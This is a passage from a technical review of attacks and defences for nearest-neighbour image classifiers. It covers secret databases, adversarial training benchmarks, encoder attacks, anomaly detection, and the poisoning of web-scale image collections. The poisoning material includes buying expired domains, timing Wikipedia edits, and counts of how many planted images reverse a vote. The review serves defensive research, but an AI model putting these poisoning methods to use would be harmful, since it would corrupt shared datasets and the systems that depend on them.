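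These results show that a secret index does not by itself protect a search engine, but they apply only partly to the web-image defence. That defence returns a class and hides the neighbours, so the attacker would not have the ranked list that this method uses. Attacks that ignore the ranking did worse on the same task. With up to 10,000 queries, three of them succeeded on at most 4% of the bird images, 29–42% of the product images and 47–95% of the clothing images.

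Attacks on search engines also have a different goal. Replacing 16 pictures of golden retrievers with 16 other pictures of golden retrievers counts as a success against a search engine, but it doesn't change the outcome of a vote. Li and colleagues also warn that their attack may fail when the database has many relevant images, and a billion photographs selected for 1,000 classes would contain a great many for most classes.

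Compressing the stored features is unlikely to help the defender much. *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval* (2020) presents an attack on systems that use the same kind of compression as Mahajan and colleagues' index.

Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder mainly for attackers who want to copy the defence exactly. It protects much less against an attacker who has a similar feature extractor and a few photographs of the wrong class. The published experiments do not establish how small a perturbation such an attacker would need on ImageNet.

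### The current standing of adversarial training

Adversarial training does not depend on hiding anything. Its usual test gives the attacker the whole network and runs AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255 on ImageNet. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give these results for four adversarially trained networks on a sample of 1,000 images:

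| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

These figures are typical of the leading models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 30 ImageNet models listed for this limit by RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. They averaged 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best model reached 62.1%, with 78.8% on clean images. That model adds a component called MeanSparse to a Swin-L network. Its score may be slightly too high, because RobustBench reports that an attack tailored to MeanSparse lowered another model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.3% to 73.1%. The plain Swin-L in the table scored about the same.

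The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and it omits the highest published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack and 83.9% on clean images for a much larger network trained on about a billion web images. Web-scale data can thus contribute to robustness through training, in which case the defender has no database to search or keep secret when the system is in use.

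Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by about as much as the web-image defence does. According to Bunzel, the adversarially trained ImageNet models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same architectures. Adding the search over a billion selected images lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 8.0 points.

Accuracy under attack is much harder to compare. The web-image defence's 46.2% looks better than the 42.2% for the adversarially trained ResNet-101, but the tests differ in several ways:

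- **Knowledge.** AutoAttack has full access to the network. The 46.2% comes from ten steps of PGD by an attacker who ignored the search, and the defence did much worse against attackers who took it into account.
- **Perturbation size.** The web-image tests were harder in this respect, since they allowed an RMS change of about 7.6/255 for an image of medium brightness, compared with at most 4/255 here.
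- **Type of limit.** The web-image tests limited the total Euclidean length, and robustness to one type of limit may not carry over to another. The network behind the 71.0% has an accuracy of only 46.7% when the limit applies to the sum of all the changes.
- **Architecture.** The best adversarially trained networks are newer and much larger than a ResNet-50. Part of their lead may come from that.

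The leaderboard's rules would also exclude the web-image defence. *RobustBench* (2020) generally accepts only models with non-zero gradients, because testing other models with standard attacks may greatly overestimate their robustness. The gradient of a nearest-neighbour vote is zero almost everywhere, so the defence would need an attack written specially for it, and such attacks are difficult to standardise.

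Even among models that meet the rules, the ranking can change with the perturbation size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the $L_\infty$ limit for ten ImageNet models, and every model moved at least two places in the ranking. Comparing adversarial training with a web-image search would therefore require measuring the accuracy of both over a range of perturbation sizes, under attacks designed for each.

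## What the database contains and who can add to it

Keeping a database secret makes it harder for an attacker to copy, but does not stop the attacker from adding images to it. Whether an attacker can add images depends on where the images come from and when the defender collects them.

### Where the images come from

The largest databases in the published tests contain hashtagged photographs from a social media site, and outsiders cannot download them. The public alternative in the same tests was YFCC-100M. According to *YFCC100M* (2015), it contains about 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. Nobody sorted the photographs into classes, but the database includes text from the uploaders. *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015) lists titles, tags and descriptions among the metadata, along with the time, the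 camera model and sometimes the location.

Anyone can still download YFCC-100M without an account from a public storage area, where AWS lists 99,171,688 image files. A tiny percentage of the originals had disappeared from Flickr before the organisers could copy them, according to SIGMM Records' *Practical Guide to Using the YFCC100M and MMCOMMONS on a Budget*, but the stored copies give every researcher the same set of images.

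LAION-5B, released in 2022, is much larger, with more than 5.85 billion entries (LAION, 2023). LAION, a German non-profit organisation, took the entries from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Each entry links to an image elsewhere on the web and includes a caption from the web page. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023, after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. It announced a cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, the following August (LAION, 2024).

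| Collection | Images | Text with each image | Selection | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, unselected | 50 billion | Hashtags | Random | Held by the company |
| Social media, selected | 1 billion | Hashtags | At least one of 1,500 hashtags | Held by the company |
| YFCC-100M | 99.2 million | Uploaders' titles, tags and descriptions | Creative Commons licence | Open download |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion links | Captions from web pages | Common Crawl, with filters | Withdrawn in 2023 |
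| Re-LAION-5B | 5.53 billion links | Captions from web pages | LAION-5B after removals | For research, after users state their affiliation |

Re-LAION-5B has more than five times as many entries as the selected social media database. A defender who copied the web-image scheme could use its captions to select relevant images, as Dubey and colleagues used hashtags. The images take up several hundred terabytes, but the defender could delete each one after computing its search vector. The vectors would need about 5.7 terabytes at 1,024 bytes each.

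### Searching the live web

No published defence against adversarial images appears to query a live search engine. *Knowledge Expansion and Counterfactual Interaction for Reference-Based Phishing Detection* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the most similar system, a phishing detector called DynaPhish. Reference-based detectors keep a list of company logos and web addresses. If a page shows PayPal's logo but has an address other than the one listed, the detector raises an alarm. It misses fake pages for companies that are not on its list.

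DynaPhish extends the list while it runs. When it finds an unknown logo, it accepts the page as genuine if the page ranks highly in a Google search and has existed for a long time. Otherwise, it identifies the company's name from the logo, searches for that name and compares the logo with those on the top results. A match gives it the company's real address. This raised by 28% the share of phishing pages that existing detectors caught.

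Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPhish*, found that DynaPhish's live search took an average of 10.6 seconds per page, and that DynaPhish sometimes missed fake pages whose logos looked different from those in the search results. They instead used a stored collection of about 20,000 brands, with several logos for each, which made image-based detectors at least 30 times faster than DynaPhish.

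An image defence that searched a live index could retrieve images of recent objects and events, which a snapshot from 2014 or 2022 lacks. But the defender could no longer compute all the votes in advance, and would have to download and classify up to 50 new images for each query. The results would also change from day to day, so nobody could repeat a robustness test exactly. Users would lose some privacy too, because search providers store and analyse the images people submit, as *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019) points out.

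An attacker could use the same search engine to see which neighbours the defence would receive and adjust the input accordingly, as in the attack on Bing Visual Search. The attacker could also publish images and wait for the engine to index them. Liu and colleagues describe this problem for DynaPhish. An attacker could publish a harmless page, wait months until the detector treats it as legitimate, and then turn it into a phishing page.

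### Reversing a vote with planted images

An attacker can poison a nearest-neighbour database without access to the classifier's training. Suppose $K=50$ and an unaltered photograph of a dog has 30 neighbours labelled "dog" and 20 labelled "sofa". If the attacker adds an image labelled "sofa" that is closer to the photograph than the current fiftieth neighbour, the new image replaces that neighbour in the vote.

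If the displaced neighbour was a dog, the vote becomes 29 to 21. Five such replacements produce a 25–25 tie, and six give "sofa" a majority of 26 to 24. Displacing a sofa leaves the score unchanged. In the worst case for the attacker, the 20 sofas are the most distant neighbours, so the first 20 planted images change nothing and the attacker needs 26 in total. If dogs and sofas are evenly mixed by distance, about nine are enough.

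An attacker who already has the photograph can easily plant images close to it, since a slightly altered copy will usually be closer than any natural neighbour. With 26 copies, which would make up 0.0000026% of a database of a billion images, the attacker controls more than half of the vote. But the attack affects only photographs near the planted images, so causing errors everywhere would take far more copies.

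Selecting images at random hardly helps the defender. If the defender keeps a random half of the available images, an attacker who uploads 52 can expect about 26 to enter the database. The attacker has to upload them before the defender collects the images.

### When the classifier supplies the votes

Since a false hashtag cannot change a vote in the web-image defence, the attacker needs an image $z$ that the search places near the photograph $x$ but the classifier reads as a sofa. One way to look for it is to minimise

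$$\|g(z)-g(x)\|^2+c\,L(h(z),\text{sofa})$$

where $g$ computes search vectors, $h$ is the classifier, $L$ is its loss and $c$ balances the two goals. The planted image is then itself an adversarial example.

The two goals conflict, because $g$ consists of most of the classifier's layers, and images with similar search vectors tend to receive similar predictions. But the search vector keeps only 256 numbers from a much larger layer output, so images with nearly the same vector can still differ in what the remaining layers receive. The attacker also has more freedom than in an ordinary attack, since a planted image has no limit on pixel changes and need not resemble any particular original, as long as it looks innocent enough for the defender to keep. Dubey and colleagues did not test poisoning, so it is unknown how easily an attacker could find such images.

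Confidence weighting suppresses irrelevant photographs, but it would also give more influence to planted images that the classifier labels with high confidence. Suppose the classifier gives each of 50 natural neighbours a probability of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for sofa, and is certain that each planted image is a sofa. With uniform weights, the attacker has to replace 19 neighbours to change the prediction to sofa. With the diversity weights from the main experiments, each planted image has a weight of 20 and each natural neighbour about 9.9, so replacing 12 is enough.

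### Altering a web collection

Unlike the images in a stored snapshot, those in a public collection of links can change after the list is published, because whoever controls a web address can replace the image there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can gain this control by buying expired domain names that some of the links point to. The attacker then serves new images to anyone who later downloads the collection. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the collection's publisher and its later users see different images.

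They estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 408 million links. That is about 40,000 images. If a defender used the collection as its database, an attacker could plant 26 images around each of about 1,500 target photographs. New collections are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

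The attack works only if someone downloads the images afterwards. Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens by buying six expired domains for each of ten collections and counting the requests to them. They identified at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month. They served no poisoned images and found no evidence that anyone had used the method maliciously. In one older collection, a single domain had both a new owner and changed images, but the owner was just showing advertisements.

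They tested the effect on a trained model by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. The model misclassified the chosen photograph as intended in 60% of cases. Attacking a nearest-neighbour vote could need far fewer images, because the attacker can concentrate them around one input and does not depend on what a network learns from them.

Several publishers have since added cryptographic hashes to protect six collections, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. A hash is a short fingerprint of an image that changes if even one bit of the image changes. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download program. LAION also used its hashes to find and remove illegal material for Re-LAION-5B. But three web collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

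Strict hash checks also discard images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A defender who accepted only exact matches would lose two thirds of the database. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. No hash protects against an image that was already poisoned when the publisher recorded its hash.

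Regular database updates give an attacker another opportunity. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article for its public snapshots, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the change even if an editor soon reversed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles were open to this attack. A defender who updates an image database on a fixed schedule would face a similar risk, and could reduce it by collecting images in random order or holding new ones for review.

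### How many planted images a vote can tolerate

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove a limit on the damage. Let the winning class have $s_a$ votes and the runner-up $s_b$. Adding, deleting or changing one stored item replaces at most one neighbour, which reduces the gap between the two classes by at most two. The prediction therefore stays the same after any

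$$\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+t}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the winning class also wins ties and 0 if it loses them. For a vote of 30 to 20, this gives five or four, exactly one fewer than the attacker needs in the best case. The certificate holds wherever the attacker places the items. Copies of one image count separately.

With $K=50$, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 changes. Jia and colleagues used $k=5{,}000$ in their main tests, where a unanimous vote tolerates about 2,500. Larger values of $k$ lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data but made the certified accuracy fall more slowly as the number of changes grew. A billion-image database might allow a large $K$ with less loss of accuracy, since an input could have thousands of relevant neighbours, but no one has published a test of this.

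They also studied a vote among all items within a fixed radius $r$, where a planted image adds a vote without displacing another item. In the 30-to-20 example, an attacker who can only add images needs 11 to win outright, instead of as few as six. This helps against people who can upload photographs but cannot delete other people's.

A fixed radius also allows a better guarantee for several test inputs together. Deleting a stored image of a dog removes a vote for "dog" but not for "sofa", so an attacker with a limited number of changes may be able to reverse either of two predictions but not both. With 1,000 poisoned items among the 60,000 MNIST training digits, certifying the inputs together raised certified accuracy by 15.1%. The result was 22.9% higher than for bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the data, and 40.8% higher than for a method that splits the data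 into many separate parts and trains one classifier on each.

The theorem covers votes by label, but the same argument works for an unweighted average of predictions. Replacing one of $K$ neighbours can reduce the gap $G$ between the two highest average probabilities by at most $2/K$, so the prediction stays the same if fewer than $KG/2$ neighbours are replaced. If the averages are 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for the next class, with $K=50$, the prediction is still dog after any nine replacements. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who also alters the input, because the new input may have different neighbours and a smaller gap.

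Both guarantees also hold only if the feature extractor is trustworthy. Jia and colleagues mostly used features computed by a fixed formula, because someone might have poisoned a pretrained network. When they switched to CLIP and assumed that it was clean, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned items rose by 43.0%. Carlini and colleagues showed, with an attack on CLIP training, that this assumption can fail.

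Language models that answer questions from retrieved documents face the same threat, and researchers are developing similar guarantees for them. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far poisoned texts can shift the combined result of a search. One motivation for it was that RobustRAG, an earlier certified method, has to generate several answers for each question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes methods that give more weight to authoritative sources. An image defence could similarly limit the votes from any one account or website, so that an attacker would need many accounts or websites.

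### Duplicates, gaps and removals

Popular pictures appear on many websites, so several of the 50 neighbours may be copies of one photograph. Each extra copy adds a vote but hardly any evidence, because if the classifier mislabels the photograph, it makes the same mistake for every copy. Removing duplicates would help and would force an attacker to make planted images differ from one another. An attacker could still get past the check by cropping or altering each copy enough.

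A database may also have too few images of a class. If a class has only ten stored images and the classifier labels each neighbour with certainty, that class can receive at most ten of the 50 votes. Such gaps can appear quickly in phishing detection. Li and colleagues compared two collections of phishing pages gathered at least about two years apart and found that only 118 of the 391 brands in the newer collection were also in the older one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that one logo-based detector's detection rate fell from 87.97% to 70.47% in a broader test. It attributes this mainly to fixed reference lists and logos that differ from the stored versions.

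Adding examples can close such gaps without retraining. *Class-RAG* (2024) describes a content-moderation classifier that consults a library of examples. When its developers added examples from an unfamiliar dataset, the classifier's score on obfuscated inputs from that dataset rose from 0.235 to 0.677. Being able to update the library easily is useful only if the defender controls who adds the examples.

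Removal requests usually affect a negligible share of a database with billions of images. For Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed 2,236 links to suspected illegal material and also acted on 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children. A defender can delete the matching entries from a nearest-neighbour database without retraining. The certificate of Jia and colleagues also covers deletions, so the winner of a 30-to-20 vote would stay the same if any four images were deleted.

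LAION's broader filtering for unsafe content could matter more. It used automatic scores to remove about 65 million entries from one version of the collection and 176 million from a stricter one. The stricter version lacks most sexually explicit images, so a filter that used it as a database to block such images might find mainly harmless neighbours for an explicit picture and let it through.

### Open or private

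An outsider found the illegal links in LAION-5B because the collection was open to inspection. LAION argues that such scrutiny makes open datasets safer. Outsiders can also look for duplicates, missing classes and signs of poisoning, and can repeat robustness tests. They can't do any of this with the social media databases, so nobody outside the company can check the results for 50 billion images or find out how many of those images, if any, were planted.

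If the database is open, an attacker can copy it, simulate the search, and choose targets whose votes are close. In the example, the attacker could pick a photograph with a vote of 30 to 20 and work out in advance that six images will reverse it. With a private database, the attacker would have to guess how many images are needed, and might plant 26 to be safe. Keeping the database private therefore adds only a little work for the attacker, and it prevents outsiders from inspecting the contents.

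A frozen snapshot with published hashes, such as a checked copy of YFCC-100M, protects best against later changes, though its photographs will become outdated. Inspection is less reliable for collections of links, because people who download the same list at different times get different images. An audit of one copy may therefore miss images that someone planted in another.

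## Nearest-neighbour decisions over pretrained image and text encoders

Most of the defences so far take their features from a classifier trained for the specific task. Newer ones use a large pretrained encoder that anyone can download. The developer freezes the encoder's parameters and adapts the system to a new task by changing only the database. Two such encoders are CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels.

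Developers choose this design mainly because a database is easier to update than a network, but the design can also be very accurate. In *Integrating kNN with Foundation Models for Adaptable and Privacy-Aware Image Classification*, Doerrich, Archut and colleagues (2024) took a majority vote among ten neighbours in DINOv2's feature space and classified 98.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Orhan's cache, used alone, had been about 89% accurate. On photographs of skin lesions, the vote was 69.8% accurate, compared with 62.1% for a network trained on such images. On chest X-rays, it was 89.9% accurate, well below the 98.1% of a specialised network.

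The disadvantage for security is that every attacker can have an exact copy of the feature extractor.

### A visual memory for ImageNet

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of this design in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*. They pass each ImageNet training image through DINOv2 or CLIP once and store the resulting vector with the image's label. To classify a new image, the system computes its vector, finds the stored vectors with the smallest cosine distance to it (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and takes a weighted vote of their labels.

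They compared four ways of weighting the neighbours. The table gives the weight of the $i$-th neighbour at distance $d$ and the accuracy with the large version of DINOv2. The third column is an example with the first neighbour at distance 0.2 and the fiftieth at 0.4.

| Weighting | Weight | Fiftieth neighbour's weight relative to the first | Accuracy, 10 neighbours | Accuracy, 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
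| Plurality | $1$ | 100% | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Distance | $e^{-d}$ | 82% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Softmax | $e^{-d/0.07}$ | 6% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Rank | $1/(2+i)$ | 6% | 83.5% | 83.3% |

Distant neighbours are more often wrong, so giving them too much weight lowers accuracy. Distance weighting barely differs from an equal vote because cosine distances vary little. Softmax weighting is Orhan's formula with $\theta$ of about 14, applied only to the nearest items. Rank weighting uses only the order of the neighbours and was the least sensitive to how many were used.

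At its best setting, the visual memory was 83.6% accurate. Orhan and Lake's cache stored the same 1.28 million training images and reached 64.1%, so most of the improvement must come from the encoder. A linear classifier trained on the DINOv2 features did better, at 86.3%. Geirhos and colleagues also gave the 50 nearest neighbours' images and labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that accepts both text and images, and asked it to label the new image. This raised accuracy to 88.5%. Without the neighbours, Gemini was 69.6% accurate.

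To test a larger memory, they added images from JFT-3B, a Google collection, and ignored its labels. A separate classifier labelled the images instead, so machine predictions supplied most of the votes, as in the web-image defence. The error kept falling up to a billion images. Their fitted curve for the large DINOv2 is

$$\log_{10}(\text{error in \%})=2.0704-0.9434\,\log_{10}(\log_{10}n)$$

where $n$ is the number of stored images. It gives an error of about 21.7% for a million images, 18.8% for ten million, 16.5% for 100 million and 14.8% for a billion. Each tenfold increase therefore helps less than the one before, whereas Dubey and colleagues had seen a roughly constant gain per doubling.

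The memory is easy to edit. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 classes that ImageNet lacks, and the system recognised about 87% of the test images from those classes without any training. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. They also counted how often each stored image had contributed to a wrong decision on the training set and reduced the weight of those that did so most often, which increased accuracy to 84.1%. This reweighting might not catch images planted by an attacker, because an image placed near one target photograph could leave the decisions on all training images unaffected.

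Neither Doerrich and colleagues nor Geirhos and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations. The visual memory classified 58.8% of ImageNet-A correctly, or 61.1% with the JFT images. ImageNet-A's pictures are known as "natural adversarial examples", but they are unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, not images perturbed to mislead the memory.

Rank weighting could make an attack somewhat easier. With 50 neighbours, the nearest nine hold just over half of the total weight, so an attacker can win the vote by filling those nine places with images of one wrong class. If all neighbours counted equally, the attacker would need 26 places.

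### Attacks on the encoder itself

An attacker who has the encoder doesn't need to know what the system does with the features. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, alter an image so that its feature vector points as far as possible from its original direction. If $f$ is the encoder and $\mu$ the average feature vector of a set of ordinary images, the attack minimises

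$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\;f(x)-\mu\big)$$

over small perturbations $\delta$. Subtracting $\mu$ matters because the vectors of some encoders all point in roughly the same direction. For example, $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98 and look almost identical, but after subtraction of $(10,0)$ they point in opposite directions.

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and outputs a vector for each patch and another, called the class token, for the whole image. An attacker can target either kind of vector. Pulfer and colleagues trained a simple classifier and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, on the frozen features of the smallest DINOv2. They then compared attacks on the features with attacks designed for each task. All the perturbations had an RMS size of about 2.5/255. They scored segmentation by how well the predicted regions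 overlapped the true ones.

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| The classifier | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| The segmentation model | 40.6% | 9.2% |

Attacking the patch vectors reduced performance on each task nearly as much as an attack designed for that task. An attack on the segmentation model, by contrast, left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

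The same method also disrupted image retrieval, which is closer to a nearest-neighbour decision. The task was to find photographs of the same Oxford building, scored by how highly the correct ones ranked. On the easiest queries, the score fell from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest. CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet test set fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.

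Dubey and colleagues' feature attack on the web-image defence also ignored the class, so the attacked image could have stayed among pictures of the correct class. Attacks on DINOv2 that ignore the class evidently do move images out of the correct class's region. Pulfer and colleagues used a linear classifier, not a k-NN vote, and a vote over many stored images might behave differently, but the retrieval test shows that the nearest neighbours change.

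A defender can make the attack less effective by modifying the encoder. When Pulfer and colleagues retrained all of DINOv2's parameters on ImageNet, accuracy on adversarial images made for the public version was 92.4% across ten easily distinguished classes, compared with 0.2% without retraining. A lighter method that adds a few adjustable parameters raised accuracy to only 10.4%. But full retraining gives up the convenience of a frozen encoder and requires new vectors for the whole database. The test also did not cover an attacker who obtains the retrained network.

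Using a less common encoder may help too, since attacks transferred inconsistently between different encoders, even between two sizes of the same one.

### A memory bank for detecting defects

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked and then tried to defend a nearest-neighbour system built on DINOv2. The system inspects manufactured objects by comparing them with a few photographs of normal ones, which its operator supplies, and treats anything unlike them as a possible defect.

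DINOv2 divides each 448-by-448-pixel photograph into 1,024 patches and gives every patch a vector of 384 numbers. The patch vectors of the reference photographs form the database, here called a memory bank. Four photographs provide 4,096 vectors, before the system adds rotated copies or removes the background for some categories. For a new photograph, the system measures the cosine distance from every patch to the nearest stored patch. These distances form a map of likely defects, and the average of the largest 1%, about ten patches, is the photograph's score.

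#### Gradients from a learned distance

The attacker wants normal objects to receive high scores and defective ones low scores. Unlike the result of a vote, the distance to the nearest stored vector has a gradient, but Khan and Krawczyk argue that this gradient is too noisy to guide an attack because the nearest vector keeps changing. They therefore trained a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict the distance directly from a patch's feature vector.

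Khan and Krawczyk trained the probe on 50 normal photographs that were not in the memory bank. They computed the true distance $d$ for each patch and used $\log(1+d)$ as the training target, since the raw distances vary widely. On new patches, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the true distances in every category.

The attack then uses 20 steps of PGD, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value, to maximise

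$$\frac{1}{|I_0|}\sum_{j\in I_0}\hat a_j(x)-\frac{1}{|I_1|}\sum_{j\in I_1}\hat a_j(x)$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the probe's prediction for patch $j$, $I_0$ contains the normal patches and $I_1$ the defective ones. The attacker must therefore know where the defects are.

Like AdvKNN's imitation network, the probe may overestimate robustness. It was trained only on patches from normal photographs, so its predictions for defects are extrapolations. Khan and Krawczyk also do not compare it with an attack that follows the true distance and updates the nearest neighbour at each step.

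Even so, the attack was very effective, as the table shows for tests with four reference photographs. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the DkNN tests, applied here to defective and normal photographs. PRO, or per-region overlap, measures how well the map covers each defective region.

| Dataset and measure | Unaltered, no defence | PGD, no defence | PGD, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
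|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, AUROC | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA, AUROC | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD, AUROC | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| MVTec-AD, PRO | 92.4% | 11.3% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| VisA, PRO | 92.5% | 20.7% | 72.1% | 79.1% |
| MPDD, PRO | 90.5% | 5.9% | 59.2% | 52.1% |

An AUROC of 25.8% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. After the attack, normal objects usually looked more suspicious than defective ones.

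#### Repairing the features

The defence has two parts, and neither changes DINOv2. The FeaturePurifier is a small network that tries to undo the attack's effect on each patch vector $p$:

$$h(p)=p+V_2\max(V_1p+c_1,\,0)+c_2$$

Training adjusts the matrices $V_1$ and $V_2$ and the vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$. Since $V_2$ and $c_2$ start at zero, the purifier initially leaves every vector unchanged. If $\tilde p$ is the altered version of a clean vector $p$, training minimises the average of

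$$\|h(\tilde p)-p\|^2+\|h(p)-p\|^2$$

so the purifier learns to restore altered vectors and leave clean ones alone. If an attack moves a vector from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,0.5)$, for example, the ideal correction adds $(0.4,-0.5)$.

The training data consist of four noisy copies and one adversarial copy of each reference photograph. The adversarial copies are made using the probe, which was trained on 50 other photographs, so setting up the defence takes more images than the four in the memory bank. Khan and Krawczyk nevertheless describe it as using only the reference photographs.

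The other part, PatchShift, relies on the fixed grid that DINOv2 uses to divide an image into patches. An adversarial perturbation is tuned to this grid, so moving the image by a few pixels disturbs the match. PatchShift makes eight versions of the photograph, one unshifted and the rest with up to seven rows and columns removed from the top and left. It measures the neighbour distances for each version and takes the median at every position. The median ignores a few extreme distances from versions in which the perturbation still fits the grid.

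On MVTec-AD, the purifier alone gave an AUROC of 78.4% under attack and PatchShift alone gave 53.7%. Combining them gave 76.2%, slightly below the purifier alone, but improved PRO from 52.8% to 64.4%. The purifier therefore contributes most to recognising defective objects, while the shifts help to locate the defects.

Khan and Krawczyk report gains of about 27% in AUROC and 51% in PRO, measured in percentage points. These are the smallest gains across the three datasets. With the defence, AUROC on MPDD rose from 32.1% to 59.4%, and PRO on VisA rose from 20.7% to 72.1%. The largest AUROC gain was 50 points, on MVTec-AD. But part of the AUROC gain comes from undoing a reversed ranking, and an AUROC of 59.4% is still close to guessing. The defence had little effect on most results for unaltered photographs, although PRO on MPDD fell from 90.5% to 84.4%.

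#### What the adaptive attack assumed

The PGD attack in the table does not account for the defence. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows both parts of the defence. This attack computes gradients through the purifier and averages them over ten random shifts at each step, using an approximation where the shift has no useful gradient. Khan and Krawczyk's discussion implies that the probe still supplies the distances.

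This attack lowered AUROC by another nine points on MVTec-AD and four on MPDD. But on three of the six measures it did less damage than the attack that ignored the defence, including PRO on VisA, which was seven points higher. An attacker with more knowledge can always reuse the simpler attack, so these results suggest that the adaptive attack was not working well. They do not support the paper's conclusion that the adaptive attack rules out gradient masking.

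Under the more damaging attack in each row of the table, the smallest gain over the undefended system falls to 23 points for AUROC and 46 for PRO. A better attack could reduce both gains further.

On MVTec-AD, the DINOv2 system beats PatchGuard, a detector adversarially trained on the full training set, only if the attacker ignores the defence. Its AUROC is then 76.2%, compared with 68.3% for PatchGuard under direct attack. Under the adaptive attack, the DINOv2 system falls slightly behind, at 67.1%. PatchGuard also leads on VisA and MPDD, with 75.8% and 70.6%. However, the DINOv2 system needs far fewer photographs and no training of the main network.

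Two other tests are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. With a Euclidean limit of 64/255, the defended system keeps an AUROC of 93.6% on MVTec-AD, which Khan and Krawczyk attribute to the nature of Euclidean attacks. But the limit applies to all 602,112 pixel values in the photograph together, so the RMS change is at most about 0.08/255, roughly a hundredth of what the main test allows. They also found that AUROC under attack fell smoothly as the limit rose to 16/255, and took this as a sign of real robustness. A smooth decline can also occur when an attack is weak at every limit.

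Larger encoders did not help. With the defence in place, AUROC on MVTec-AD under PGD was 76.2% for the smallest DINOv2, 68.0% for the next size and 69.8% for a larger one. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that deeper networks amplify small changes more, another instance of the stretch-factor problem.

### Changing the network for each query

In *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) replace feature distance with a different measure of similarity rather than repairing the features. They add a small pattern to the query image and briefly retrain the network to put the marked query in a new dummy class. They then add the same pattern to each stored image. The nearest neighbours are the images to which the retrained network assigns the highest dummy-class probability.

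They present a proof that the neighbours remain the same under larger changes to the query than with ordinary feature distance. The proof holds the retrained network fixed while the query changes, but in use the network would retrain on whatever image arrives, including one that an attacker has altered. The proof therefore does not cover an ordinary adversarial example. It also compares a guaranteed radius for the new method with the claim that ordinary retrieval may have a very small one, which does not establish that the new method is better for every query.

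Computation would be another obstacle at web scale, because the system adjusts the network for each query and then has to pass every stored image through it. It therefore cannot compute the database's vectors in advance.

### CLIP defences without a database

CLIP can classify an image without any stored images by comparing the image's vector with those of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the description with the highest cosine similarity. This is a 1-NN decision with one stored text for each class, so an attacker only has to move the image's vector closer to a different text's vector than to the correct one's. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255 reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 0.0%.

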